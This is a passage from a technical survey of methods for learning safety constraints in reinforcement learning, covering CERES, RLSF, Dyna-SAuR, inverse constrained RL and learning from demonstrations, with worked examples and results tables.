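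For the cart, $c$ would be the distance to the wall and $R$ would be the distance the cart needs to stop, which is six cells at speed 3. If the network learns four instead, it will accept speed 3 at five cells from the wall, and the cart will crash. The remedy prevents errors about the failure itself, but the network can still be wrong about the states that lead to it.

The networks described below learn constraints from failures or from an evaluator's labels. Zhang and colleagues instead infer neural constraints from expert demonstrations, an approach covered in the next section.

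### CERES: a network that draws limits on actions

An early system for learning constraints during training was CERES, which Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) at IBM Research in Tokyo presented in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*. Its constraint network took the state $s$ and returned a set of linear inequalities on the action $x$:

$$G_s\, x \le h_s.$$

Each row describes a straight boundary with the allowed actions on one side. Suppose a robot chooses a forward acceleration $x_1$ and a sideways acceleration $x_2$, and the network returns $x_1 \le 0.3$ and $x_2 \le 0.4$. If the policy proposes $(0.8, 0.1)$, the program executes the closest action that satisfies both inequalities, which is $(0.3, 0.1)$.

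The network had to learn these boundaries from labelled actions, without ever seeing a correct boundary. Pham and colleagues trained it with a loss that treats safe and unsafe cases differently. Writing $g_i x \le h_i$ for the $i$-th inequality, the loss is

$$\max_i\, \max(0,\; g_i x - h_i) \ \text{ for a safe case,} \qquad \min_i\, \max(0,\; h_i - g_i x) \ \text{ for an unsafe one.}$$

A safe action should satisfy every inequality, so its loss is the size of the worst violation. With the two limits above, the safe action $(0.5, 0.1)$ breaks the first by 0.2, so its loss is 0.2. An unsafe action should violate at least one inequality, so its loss is the smallest margin by which it satisfies any of them. The unsafe action $(0.2, 0.1)$ satisfies the limits by 0.1 and 0.3, so its loss is 0.1 and training tightens the first limit. Conacq.1 treats safe and unsafe cases differently for the same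 reason.

Minimising this loss alone doesn't work, because a network that returns only zeros has a loss of zero and restricts nothing. Pham and colleagues prevented this by having the network output the direction of each boundary as angles. They also had to prevent inequalities that no action can satisfy together, such as $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_1 \ge 2$. They constructed the inequalities so that all of them held at one point, which the network could learn, and in some space around it. The agent therefore always had an allowed action, although nothing guaranteed that this action was safe.

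Linear constraints also limit which sets of safe actions the network can represent. If two actions satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does every action between them. For example, a robot facing a pillar may be able to steer left or right safely but not go straight on. The network's constraints must then either rule out one of the safe directions or allow the collision.

### Two agents that produce the examples

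To label the actions, CERES trained two agents side by side. One, the direct agent, learned the task. When one of its runs ended in a crash, the last action was certainly unsafe. Any action followed by more than $n_s$ steps counted as safe, with $n_s$ chosen to suit the task. The remaining actions were uncertain, because any of them might have made the crash unavoidable.

A recovery agent then started from the uncertain states, with a reward of 1 for every step it survived and a penalty of $n_s$ for failing. If it survived for $n_s$ steps, the program labelled the action that had led to its starting state, and all earlier actions, as safe. If it failed in a set number of attempts, the program labelled that action and all later ones as unsafe. Like the replay procedure described earlier, CERES can halve the search by starting in the middle of a run, and it needs a simulator that can return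 to a chosen state.

In the cart's crash, the recovery agent would fail from both intermediate states, so the two braking actions would be labelled unsafe along with the acceleration. The replay procedure leaves such actions out because a learner might otherwise forbid braking where it would still help. An untrained recovery agent can also cause false prohibitions, because it may crash from a state that a better one would survive.

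The first limits were unreliable, so the program didn't always enforce them. Pham and colleagues found that a suitable probability of enforcement was the network's current accuracy on the labelled actions.

### What the collision-avoidance tests showed

Pham and colleagues first tested the constraint network without the two agents. A person steered a small disc through a maze with the mouse 500 times, which gave 7,228 safe cases. A program produced 15,994 unsafe ones by trying other moves from the same positions and keeping those that ended in a collision. It also labelled as unsafe every move that retraced the person's path backwards, although going back is harmless, so the network learned some constraints unrelated to collisions. An agent with the learned constraints still started and ended at a higher reward than one without them.

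They then tested the full method in an arena where the obstacles changed position in every episode. The agent controlled either its position directly or the forces acting on it, and with force control it could not stop immediately. The constraint network received the distances to the nearest obstacles in eight directions. In half of the tests the policy also received these distances, and in the other half it received only the positions of the agent and its target.

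CERES had its clearest advantage over ordinary PPO when the policy couldn't observe the obstacles. The constraint network could handle obstacle avoidance while the policy learned to navigate. This separation would suit a refinement loop, where the same constraint model has to keep working as the policy changes. However, Pham and colleagues reported only rewards, not the number of collisions during training. The recovery agent must have caused many, because it started from states from which recovery might already be impossible.

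### Learning a cost from labelled segments

CERES relied on an environment that reports failures. Some unsafe behaviour, such as risky overtaking, triggers no report, and people may find it easier to recognise than to define. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) addressed this case with Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF).

After each round of training, an evaluator watches some of the agent's runs. The program cuts each run into segments of a fixed length, and the evaluator labels a segment unsafe if the agent was in an unsafe state at any point in it. A network learns from these labels to assign a cost of 0 or 1 to each combination of state and action. The agent then trains for another round with PPO-Lagrangian, which penalises the inferred costs. The designer supplies the limit on total cost but not the cost function.

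A label on a segment doesn't reveal which step was to blame. In principle, a segment is safe only if every step in it is safe, so its probability of being safe is the product

$$p_{\text{safe}}(\text{segment}) = \prod_{t} p_{\text{safe}}(s_t, a_t).$$

When Chirra and colleagues trained the network to make these products match the labels, the training signal either vanished or exploded. If an untrained network gives each of 500 steps a probability of one half, the product has 150 zeros after the decimal point.

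They therefore copied the label of each segment to all its steps and trained the network to classify single steps. Let $d_g$ be how often a step appears in safe segments and $d_b$ how often it appears in unsafe ones. Under this training, the best estimate of the chance that a step is safe is $d_g/(d_g+d_b)$, the share of its appearances in safe segments. The program assigns a cost of 1 if this share is below one half.

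A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is zero and the program always marks it as unsafe. A safe step can appear in both safe and unsafe segments. Suppose a robot begins every run at the same charging point, each run is one segment, and 60 of the first 100 runs are unsafe. The charging point gets an estimate of 0.4, so the program marks it as unsafe although nothing went wrong there. If 90 of the next 100 runs are safe, the estimate rises to $130/200 = 0.65$ and the program no longer marks the point as unsafe.

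With correct labels and enough data on every step, the only errors are therefore safe steps marked as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, a policy that stays within the limit on inferred cost also stays within the limit on true cost. They also noted that the errors are certain to disappear only if each segment is a single step. BayesAcq leans towards permitting too much, because it accepts a constraint only if unsafe cases violate it about a hundred times as often as safe ones, whereas this method needs only a simple majority to prohibit a step.

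### Choosing which runs to label

An evaluator can't watch every run, so RLSF shows the evaluator only runs with enough new states. It converts each state into a short code that similar states tend to share, and counts the codes in the runs already labelled. A run goes to the evaluator if it contains at least a fixed number of states whose codes haven't appeared in those labelled runs. The number of requests falls as training goes on, without anyone setting a schedule.

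Chirra and colleagues compared choosing new runs with choosing runs at random and choosing those the network was least certain about. Choosing new runs worked best, with about 1,950 requests compared with 2,000 for the alternatives. In a separate check, the network was less accurate on new runs than on familiar ones, which is why labels for new runs are more useful.

### How well the inferred costs worked

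Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven simulated robot tasks and three driving scenarios. The table shows six of the robot tasks and compares the average result of RLSF with the best run of an agent that trained with PPO-Lagrangian and had access to the true cost. The last column gives the share of steps with a violation for the first four tasks and the total cost per episode for the other two.

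| Task | One label covers | Runs labelled | Return (cost known / inferred) | Violations or cost (known / inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle | whole run | 890 | 45.3 / 36.4 | 0.40% / 1.90% |
| Car, circle | whole run | 1,063 | 14.3 / 9.4 | 0.84% / 0.54% |
| Half-cheetah | whole run | 4,113 | 2,787 / 2,113 | 0.42% / 0.06% |
| Walker | whole run | 4,170 | 2,947 / 2,783 | 0.16% / 0.05% |
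| Point robot, goals | one step | 7,892 | 26.2 / 24.7 | 34.2 / 35.1 (limit 40) |
| Point robot, pushing | one step | 6,409 | 6.0 / 2.7 | 26.1 / 30.5 (limit 35) |

On the first four tasks, at most a few thousand labels produced fairly safe agents, usually with somewhat lower return. The last two needed a label for every step. The obstacles there are small and the robot touches them only briefly, so a label on a long segment gives little information about where the contact happened. With runs of 1,000 steps, the goal task required almost 8 million labels. The driving scenarios also needed single-step labels, because an untrained driver was so unsafe that every longer segment would have been unsafe, leaving the network no safe segments for comparison.

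A script that knew the true cost supplied all these labels without mistakes. A person could label a thousand whole runs but not 8 million steps. Chirra and colleagues named noisy human feedback as an open problem.

The inferred costs also worked for a different robot. Chirra and colleagues left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the network's input, then used the costs learned with the simple point robot to train a four-legged one from scratch. On the goal task, the four-legged robot achieved a return of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 for a robot trained with the true cost. The refinement loop could reuse a constraint model in the same way, as long as the rule concerns the robot's surroundings and not the robot itself.

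### Why over-strict costs persist

Like the other loops, RLSF gathers no labels in regions whose cost the network overestimates, because the agent avoids them. Chirra and colleagues used this to explain why agents became too cautious when the program kept only the labels from about the last two rounds. The main evidence that parts of such a region are safe comes from older runs, before the agent began avoiding it.

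Raising the cost limit to correct for the excess caution improved the results in the car's circle task. However, safety is guaranteed only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, and the size of the overestimate is unknown in practice.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) later compared RLSF with their own method, PbCRL, and found much stronger caution. In PbCRL, people label runs as safe or unsafe and also judge which of two runs is better. The table shows two of their tasks.

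| Method | Goal task: return | Goal task: cost (limit 20) | Button task: return | Button task: cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost known | 23.5 | 20.7 | 9.0 | 38.3 |
| RLSF | 5.8 | 8.2 | −2.0 | 4.3 |
| Standard preference model | 24.3 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 50.8 |
| PbCRL | 23.4 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 37.5 |

RLSF stayed far below the limits but made little progress on the task. Li, Ruan and Geng attribute this to the overestimation that comes from learning on segments. The problem didn't arise in Chirra and colleagues' own goal task, where every step had a label.

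The standard preference model failed in the opposite direction because it learns to rank runs, and a ranking doesn't determine the average cost. Suppose nine runs each cost 10 and a tenth costs 30, so the average is 12. If the tenth costs 200 instead, the average rises to 29, but the ranking stays the same, and the safety labels also stay the same if the limit is 20. Accidents often produce such extreme runs, because a robot that has hit one obstacle tends to get into further trouble. PbCRL compensates by training the network to place unsafe runs well above the limit instead of just above it. The size of this margin is a setting, and in the PbCRL tests a value of 1 worked best, while 2 made the agents too cautious. Like the method of Chirra and colleagues, PbCRL assumes feedback without errors.

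### Dyna-SAuR: failing inside a learned model

CERES and RLSF learn from the agent's failures in its environment. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) moves most of these failures into a learned model of that environment. Its system, Dyna-SAuR, first trains seven neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. The networks disagree where they have had too little training data, so the system treats leaving the region where they agree as a failure, just like a crash.

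Engineers give Dyna-SAuR the definition of failure. In CartPole, the agent fails if the cart moves more than 4.8 units from the centre or the pole tilts by more than 0.42 radians. In Walker, a two-legged robot fails if its height leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2 or its torso tilts by more than 0.9 radians. The system has to learn which actions make such a failure unavoidable. A walker that has jumped too hard can't correct the mistake in the air, so the constraint has to prevent such a jump before take-off.

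A safety filter applies this constraint. In each state, a network returns a single linear inequality, $w \cdot a \ge b$, and the filter replaces a forbidden action with the closest allowed one, as in CERES. The network expresses the inequality through a vector $u$ of length between 0 and 1:

$$w = \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert_2}, \qquad b = \big(2\lVert u \rVert_2 - 1\big)\,\lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

The direction of $u$ determines which side of the boundary is allowed, and its length determines how strict the limit is. In CartPole, the action is a force between −1 and 1. If $u = 0.75$, then $w = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, so the agent must push the cart to the right with a force of at least 0.5. If $u = -0.25$, any force up to 0.5 is allowed. The boundary always falls within the range of possible actions, so some action remains available. When Eisele and colleagues had the network output $w$ and $b$ directly,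 it never learned a reliable filter.

The filter network is itself a reinforcement learning agent, trained only in the learned model. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that stays safe and within the region of agreement, and a penalty of 100 if it becomes unsafe or leaves that region. A small penalty on the length of $u$ discourages needless strictness. Many training runs start from states shortly before earlier failures (10 to 50 steps before in CartPole), which replaces an exact search for the last avoidable mistake. Others start from states in high-reward runs, where an unnecessary ban would do the most damage.

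Once the filter works in the model, the task agent trains with it in the actual environment for 40,000 steps. The new data improve the model and the region of agreement grows, so the next filter can allow more. Dyna-SAuR begins with many false prohibitions and gradually removes them as it explores outwards. Waga and colleagues instead began by permitting whatever the agent had not yet tried.

### How far failures fell, and what the count leaves out

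Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with three other methods over ten training runs per task: an earlier method that learns a filter by direct interaction, a model-based method without any safety mechanism, and PPO-Lagrangian. In CartPole, the cart had to reach a goal at 4.1, close to the limit of 4.8. This setup rewards moving fast and braking late. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each training run. On both tasks, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than any other method.

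In CartPole it also earned more than the two safe alternatives, and in Walker it matched PPO-Lagrangian. The method without safety earned the most in both tasks. In Walker, the region of agreement grew slowly and rewards soon stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues name this as a limitation in tasks with many variables.

The failure counts exclude the first batch of data, which Dyna-SAuR needs to build its model. This batch contained 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker, a hundred times as many as the task agent takes in one round. Eisele and colleagues collected it without safety constraints, using a controller that kept the robot balanced but replacing every second action with a random one. The other filter method and PPO-Lagrangian got the same number of uncounted steps to warm up, so the comparison is fair. But the counts show only that failures are rare once a model exists.

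Safety also depends on the model being accurate wherever its seven networks agree. Eisele and colleagues checked this in two slices of CartPole's state space. Every tested prediction in the region of agreement had an error below 0.01, and that region was smaller than the one where the model was accurate. They did not report the same check for Walker. Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, for example if the data include no slippery patches of floor.

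### The three methods compared

| | CERES | RLSF | Dyna-SAuR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who labels failures | the environment, with a recovery agent for uncertain cases | an evaluator, in the tests a script | a definition written by engineers |
| What it learns | linear limits on actions in each state | a cost of 0 or 1 for each state and action | a model of the environment and one linear limit on actions in each state |
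| How it restricts the agent | corrects the action | penalises the cost during training | corrects the action |
| Failures during training | not counted | no mechanism to prevent them early on | at most one per run in CartPole, after the initial data |

Only RLSF learns what counts as unsafe. CERES and Dyna-SAuR start with a failure signal and learn to anticipate failures, as the cart does when it learns its braking distance. Spieker's loop may need both kinds of learning, because the handwritten rules can be wrong about what is dangerous and about how early to react.

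An engineer could therefore use RLSF's inferred cost as the definition of failure for a filter like Dyna-SAuR's. The filter would then amplify errors in that cost. If RLSF marked a safe doorway as unsafe, the filter would keep the robot out of the doorway and out of every state from which the robot could not avoid entering it.

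## Learning constraints from demonstrations of safe behaviour

CERES, RLSF and Dyna-SAuR all need unsafe cases. Spieker's other suggestion was to learn from experts who already obey the rules. This avoids accidents, but the learner sees only safe cases and can't tell from them which restrictions are necessary.

The reward can supply the missing evidence. If a more rewarding path existed and the expert avoided it, something on that path is probably forbidden. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but a lion is on it, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator contains no lion, and an agent trained there on reward alone takes the lower bridge. By comparing the two routes, a learner can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without knowing why.

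### The likelihood of a set of constraints

Anwar and colleagues build on a formulation by Scobee and Sastry, which looks for the constraints that make the expert's behaviour most probable. For $N$ demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ and a set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs, the likelihood is

$$p(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\tau_i)}{Z_C}.$$

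Here $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory, and $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory contains nothing that $C$ forbids and 0 otherwise. The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently the expert picks the best option, and $Z_C$ is the sum of $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$ over all trajectories that $C$ allows.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and there are three routes, with rewards of −4 for the lower bridge, −6 for the upper bridge and −10 for a long detour. If nothing is forbidden, the expert should take the upper bridge only 12% of the time. Forbidding the lower bridge raises this to 98%. The likelihood of ten demonstrations that all use the upper bridge then rises from less than one in a billion to 83%.

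Forbidding the detour as well would raise the likelihood to 100%, although nothing suggests that the detour is dangerous. Likelihood alone therefore favours forbidding everything the expert didn't do. Scobee and Sastry's method limits this by starting with no constraints and adding whichever one increases the likelihood most. It therefore forbids the lower bridge first, and forbidding the detour then increases the likelihood very little.

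Checking every state-action pair is impractical when states and actions are continuous. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network, $\zeta$, whose output is close to 1 for allowed pairs and close to 0 for forbidden ones. Their program alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy to maximise the known reward under the current constraints.
2. Compare the policy's trajectories with the expert's, then raise $\zeta$ on the expert's steps and lower it on the policy's.

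Where the policy and the expert do the same thing, the two adjustments cancel. In the bridge example, the first policy uses the lower bridge, so $\zeta$ falls there. The next policy uses the upper bridge, as the expert does, and the constraints stop changing. An extra term in the training objective pushes $\zeta$ towards 1, which discourages needless constraints such as a ban on the detour.

In one test, an agent earned points for driving onto certain tiles of a race track. When trained on reward alone, it moved back and forth on one tile instead of driving around the track. In two others, a simulated cheetah and a four-legged ant had to stay out of an area behind their starting point, although running backwards was easier for them. With the learned constraints, agents matched the expert in all three tests.

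Anwar and colleagues then used the ant's constraints to train a simple point robot and an ant with two disabled legs, and both again reached the expert's level. Two simpler ways of learning the constraints also prevented violations in these transfer tests, but the agents earned less reward than agents without constraints, probably because the learned constraints forbade too much. The method assumes that actions have predictable outcomes, and the hidden rule for the cheetah and the ant was a single straight boundary.

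### Treating cheaper trajectories as unsafe

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) generates the unsafe examples that safe demonstrations lack. It assumes that the expert minimises a known cost, such as travel time. The method samples trajectories that do the same task at a lower cost and treats them as unsafe, since the expert would otherwise have chosen one of them. It then solves for constraints that allow the demonstrations but rule out these trajectories.

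Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, describe a version that divides the space into cells. Let $O(z)$ be 1 if cell $z$ is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The solver looks for values that satisfy

$$\sum_{z \in \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{z \in \text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1$$

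for every demonstration and every cheaper trajectory. Suppose the shortest way across a room runs through cells A, B and C, but the expert drives around them. At least one of the three must be forbidden. If demonstrations of other tasks pass through A and C, only B is left. Conacq.1 uses the same reasoning when a safe case clears some of the possible explanations for a failure.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson therefore describe the forbidden region as a shape with unknown parameters, such as a box. They sample sequences of control inputs and use a simulator to compute where each one leads. The simulator has to reproduce the robot's movement but need not contain the hazard.

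Experts are rarely perfect, so the program can allow for some inefficiency. If a demonstration took 12 seconds and the expert may be up to 20% slower than the fastest safe trajectory, only trajectories under 10 seconds count as unsafe. An 11-second trajectory might be a safe one that the expert overlooked.

For any state, the solver can then check whether the data are consistent with that state being safe, and whether they are consistent with it being unsafe. If only one is possible, the state's status is guaranteed. If both are possible, its status is unknown. These guarantees hold only if the learner's family of shapes can represent the true forbidden region. If that region consists of three boxes and the learner uses two, some states marked as guaranteed safe may be dangerous. The data can't set an upper limit on the number of boxes needed, because part of the forbidden region may never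 have affected the expert's behaviour.

*DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a robot arm that follows commands such as "stack all cubes". A language model splits each command into sub-tasks, and a controller carries them out using a cost function and constraints learned from demonstrations. A simulated controller provided the training data by demonstrating each of 90 sub-tasks 20 times. The table compares the results with those of NARRATE, an earlier system in which the language model writes the cost function and constraints, guided by examples from engineers. Each figure covers 50 simulated runs.

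| Task | Success (DEMONSTRATE / NARRATE) | Failed through collision (DEMONSTRATE / NARRATE) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack four cubes | 88% / 92% | 0% / 2% |
| Lay out a letter L | 60% / 58% | 8% / 12% |
| Build a pyramid | 80% / 76% | 10% / 22% |
| Wipe a pan | 94% / 62% | 4% / 4% |

DEMONSTRATE had no more collisions than NARRATE on any task and needed no hand-written formulas as examples. But the two systems also differ in how they obtain the cost, so the comparison doesn't show how much the learned constraints contributed.

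The latest version replaces the simulator with a model learned from the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues make small random changes to the expert's actions, predict the results with the model, and treat changed sequences that earn more reward than the expert's as unsafe. Because a sequence can earn more over a few steps but lead to low reward later, they add an estimate of the reward still to come. They prove that a sequence whose actual reward is higher must break a constraint, provided the expert's behaviour is the best possible and the reward is known.

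The new method was compared with ICSDICE, which also learns from stored data but needs additional runs that may include violations. In four mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe areas, as a share of the area covered by either, averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. On five simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the new method committed 35% to 97% fewer violations. The method still relies on predictions about actions the expert never took, and a model trained on demonstrations is least reliable for those actions.

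### Readable rules from a decision tree

In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) first fit a decision tree to the expert's data without using the reward. The tree encloses the data in boxes, and they initially forbid everything outside. In their example, experts start at the bottom left of a square, move along the bottom, and then go up the right-hand side to the top right. The tree produces two boxes that together form an L.

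The program converts the tree into a list of readable rules, such as "$x$ must not exceed 0.9". Many of these only describe where the experts happened to go. An agent therefore trains under the whole list while the program counts how often it checks each rule and how often the agent breaks it. The program drops rules with too low a ratio of violations to checks. In the published examples from larger tasks, the threshold was one violation per thousand checks.

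The reward comes back in at this point. An agent that keeps breaking a rule has found something attractive that the experts avoided, so the rule is probably real. In the example, only one prohibition survives:

$$0.1 < x < 0.7 \quad \text{and} \quad y > 0.3.$$

It covers the upper left of the square, where an unrestricted agent would take a shortcut. This pruning can also delete a correct rule if the current task gives the agent no reason to break it. A later agent with a different task would then lack that protection.

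Baert and colleagues support a safety guarantee by arguing that the boxes form a convex set, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its points. A union of boxes need not be convex, and the L-shaped one in their example isn't, so the guarantee doesn't follow.

Baert and colleagues also learned rules from recorded traffic on German motorways. Agents trained with these rules left the road and collided less often than agents trained with a hand-designed penalty for both. Because the rules are readable, people can see where they go wrong. One forbids driving slower than 20.67 metres per second, or about 74 km/h, which would rule out stopping in a traffic jam. Another, which the researchers themselves call debatable, pushes the agent towards the left or middle lane.

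### SafeQIL: safer values without explicit rules

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) change how the agent values its actions instead of learning a constraint model. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, uses a network to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, the agent receives a penalty of $\log \phi(s)$, which is −0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and −4.6 for 0.01. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the expert's action in a comparable demonstrated state. The agent can still recover by returning to familiar states.

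People recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks by controlling the robot with a keyboard. The table shows average reward and safety cost per episode. VICRL is a later method related to Anwar and colleagues' method, and SAC is a standard algorithm trained without constraints.

| Task | People (reward / cost) | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 27.5 / 49.2 |
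| Point robot, circle | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 58.8 / 392.2 |
| Car, buttons | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 19.5 / 299.3 |
| Car, pushing | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 1.5 / 245.4 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with SAC, and its cost was lower than that of Anwar and colleagues' method on every task. But it earned much less reward than SAC, and its average reward was negative on the two car tasks. The human demonstrators had no violations, and on three tasks they also earned more reward than SafeQIL. Safe and successful behaviour was therefore possible, but none of the algorithms learned it from 40 demonstrations. SafeQIL also produces no rules that an engineer could inspect or correct.

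### Forbidden or merely unused

If two sets of constraints differ only in states that the expert never visits, demonstrations may give no reason to prefer either. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out that learners then tend to forbid too much. They address this by combining demonstrations of several tasks that share the same safety rules. For example, a kitchen robot that sees an expert only clear the table might infer that the stove is off limits, but a demonstration of cooking would show that using the stove is allowed.

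Kim and colleagues give a condition for identifying the constraint exactly. It requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, each for a different reward and each limited by the constraint. For the small robot, with 16 combinations of distance and charge and four moves, that means 64 policies. Kim and colleagues therefore aim for a policy that is about as safe as the expert and gets at least as much reward, which doesn't require the exact constraint.

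In Baert and colleagues' transfer tests, rules learned from demonstrations with too little variety worked poorly on a different task. Rules learned from a point robot pushing a box were too strict when the same robot had to drive to goals. Its average reward was 0.5, compared with 13.9 under rules learned from the goal task. The goal task's rules were too lax for pushing and roughly doubled the safety cost, from 26.2 to 54.5. The learner can also seek more informative demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) tests this approach on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm.

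It can also be unclear whether an avoided state is itself a failure or only leads inevitably to one. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that an expert who avoids failures behaves exactly like one who avoids every state from which failure is inevitable. Demonstrations therefore can't show which rule the expert follows, and under idealised conditions the learner recovers the second, which forbids more states. For example, an expert driving the cart on a dry floor never accelerates to speed 4 nine cells from the wall, so the learner can infer that this is forbidden, even though the cart wouldn't have hit anything yet.

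The wider rule catches the mistake before the crash, but it depends on both the wall and the expert's brakes, so it wouldn't be safe on the slippery floor. A rule describing only the wall's position would remain correct there, but the cart would have to work out its braking distance again.

### Dependence on the assumed reward

Most of these methods also need to know what the expert was trying to achieve. Suppose a delivery robot avoids a ramp to save its battery, but the learner assumes that only time matters. The ramp would have been faster, so the learner marks it as forbidden. Conversely, if the learner underestimates the benefit of a dangerous shortcut, it can explain the expert's detour without inferring a constraint, and the shortcut stays allowed.

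Rickenbach and colleagues reduce this risk by collecting two sets of demonstrations. They learn the cost from tasks in which no unsafe area influences the path, then use it to learn the constraints from tasks in which one does. They describe collecting both sets as cumbersome. The problem is harder when experts have different preferences, since one driver may avoid a road that another likes. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) proposes grouping the demonstrations and learning each group's preferences along with the constraints that all groups share.

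### Combining demonstrations with recorded failures

Interpreting a recorded failure requires no assumptions about the expert's goals. If the robot drives two cells towards an obstacle two cells away and crashes, the move was unsafe whatever the goal. Replaying the episode can also show which action caused the crash, whereas a higher-reward trajectory that the expert didn't take shows only that something along it is probably forbidden. Failures are therefore better evidence for a particular constraint, as long as the simulator reproduces the hazard.

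Demonstrations are more useful for learning constraints that the simulator doesn't capture. For example, simulated crossings would never reveal a lion that the simulator omits, but an expert's real-world detour around it would. Demonstrations can also teach traffic laws and local customs, which a physics simulator wouldn't normally include. They also provide examples of safe behaviour, which can remove false prohibitions from an overly strict model.

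A refinement loop could start with constraints inferred from demonstrations, but keep them in the candidate set so that tests could still remove them. The most useful tests would involve states that the demonstrations don't show to be safe or unsafe. In the room with cells A, B and C, for example, the program could run the direct route in the simulator. A crash at B would confirm the inference and locate the hazard.

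A safe run in the simulator is harder to interpret, because the expert may have had another reason to avoid the route, or the simulator may not include the hazard. If the candidate constraint concerns something the simulator models well, such as collisions with fixed furniture, the program can drop the constraint. Otherwise, it should keep the constraint and ask the expert why they avoided the route.

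## Testing the learned constraints before deployment

QuAcq2 stops when only one constraint model, up to equivalence, fits all the answers it has received. That model may still be unsafe, because the proof of convergence assumes that the candidate set can express the correct rules, every label is right, and the simulator behaves like the real environment.

### A wet floor that the model cannot represent

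Suppose the small robot slides one cell too far on a wet floor, without using any charge. It then needs $d > m + 1$ instead of $d > m$, but its log records only distance, move and battery.

If every simulated floor is dry, the learner converges to $d > m$ and $m \le b$, as before. This model is correct for every case the simulator can produce. It allows 20 of the 64 cases, but nine of those 20 end in a collision on a wet floor.

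If some simulated floors are wet, Conacq.1 may receive $(2,1,3)$ once as safe and once as a collision. No model fits both, so the version space collapses and the engineer at least finds out that something is missing. An active learner seldom asks the same question twice, so it can go wrong without any warning. In the earlier example, Conacq.2 used the test $(3,2,2)$ to decide whether $m \ne b$ was a real rule. On a wet floor this test ends in a collision, and the learner adds $m \ne b$. The remaining test, $(3,1,3)$, is safe on either floor, so the learner converges to

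$$d > m \quad \text{and} \quad m < b.$$

The robot is no longer allowed to use its last unit of charge, although doing so is harmless. It is still allowed to make the move $(3,2,3)$, which causes the same collision on the same wet floor.

Repeating each test on different floors would expose the problem, because the results would differ. The engineer could then add a variable $w$, equal to 1 on a wet floor and 0 on a dry one. The correct rule, $d > m + w$, involves three variables, so the learner also needs a new relation. If the robot can't sense wetness, it must follow $d > m + 1$ everywhere to be safe, which forbids nine moves that are safe on a dry floor.

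### Learning the relations as well

An engineer who doesn't know which relations to supply can have the learner find them. *Learning Constraint Networks over Unknown Constraint Languages* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and Himeur, 2023) describes a method that needs only the variables, their domains and labelled cases. However, some relation always fits, because a single rule over all the variables can list the recorded safe cases and forbid everything else. Such a rule fits the log perfectly but is useless for any new case.

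They therefore look for the simplest set of relations, and minimise

$$k + r^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of different relations and $r$ is the largest number of variables in any of them. Two relations between pairs of variables score 6, and one relation among three variables scores 10. If several models use the same number and size of relations, the method picks the one with the most constraints. The problem is NP-complete even for one relation on one variable, so they pass it to an optimisation solver.

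The table shows averages over five runs. Half of the cases in each run were valid solutions, and accuracy was measured on 2,000 new cases.

| Problem | Cases | Accuracy on new cases | Runs that found a model equivalent to the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 100 | 83.7% | 2 of 5 |
| Sudoku | 200 | 100% | 5 of 5 |
| Jigsaw Sudoku, first layout | 800 | 99.8% | 3 of 5 |
| Jigsaw Sudoku, first layout | 1,400 | 100% | 5 of 5 |
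| Eight queens | 184 | 99% | 0 of 5 |
| Golomb ruler, 10 marks | 400 | 76.4% | 0 of 5 |
| Golomb ruler, 10 marks | 3,200 | 100% | 5 of 5 |

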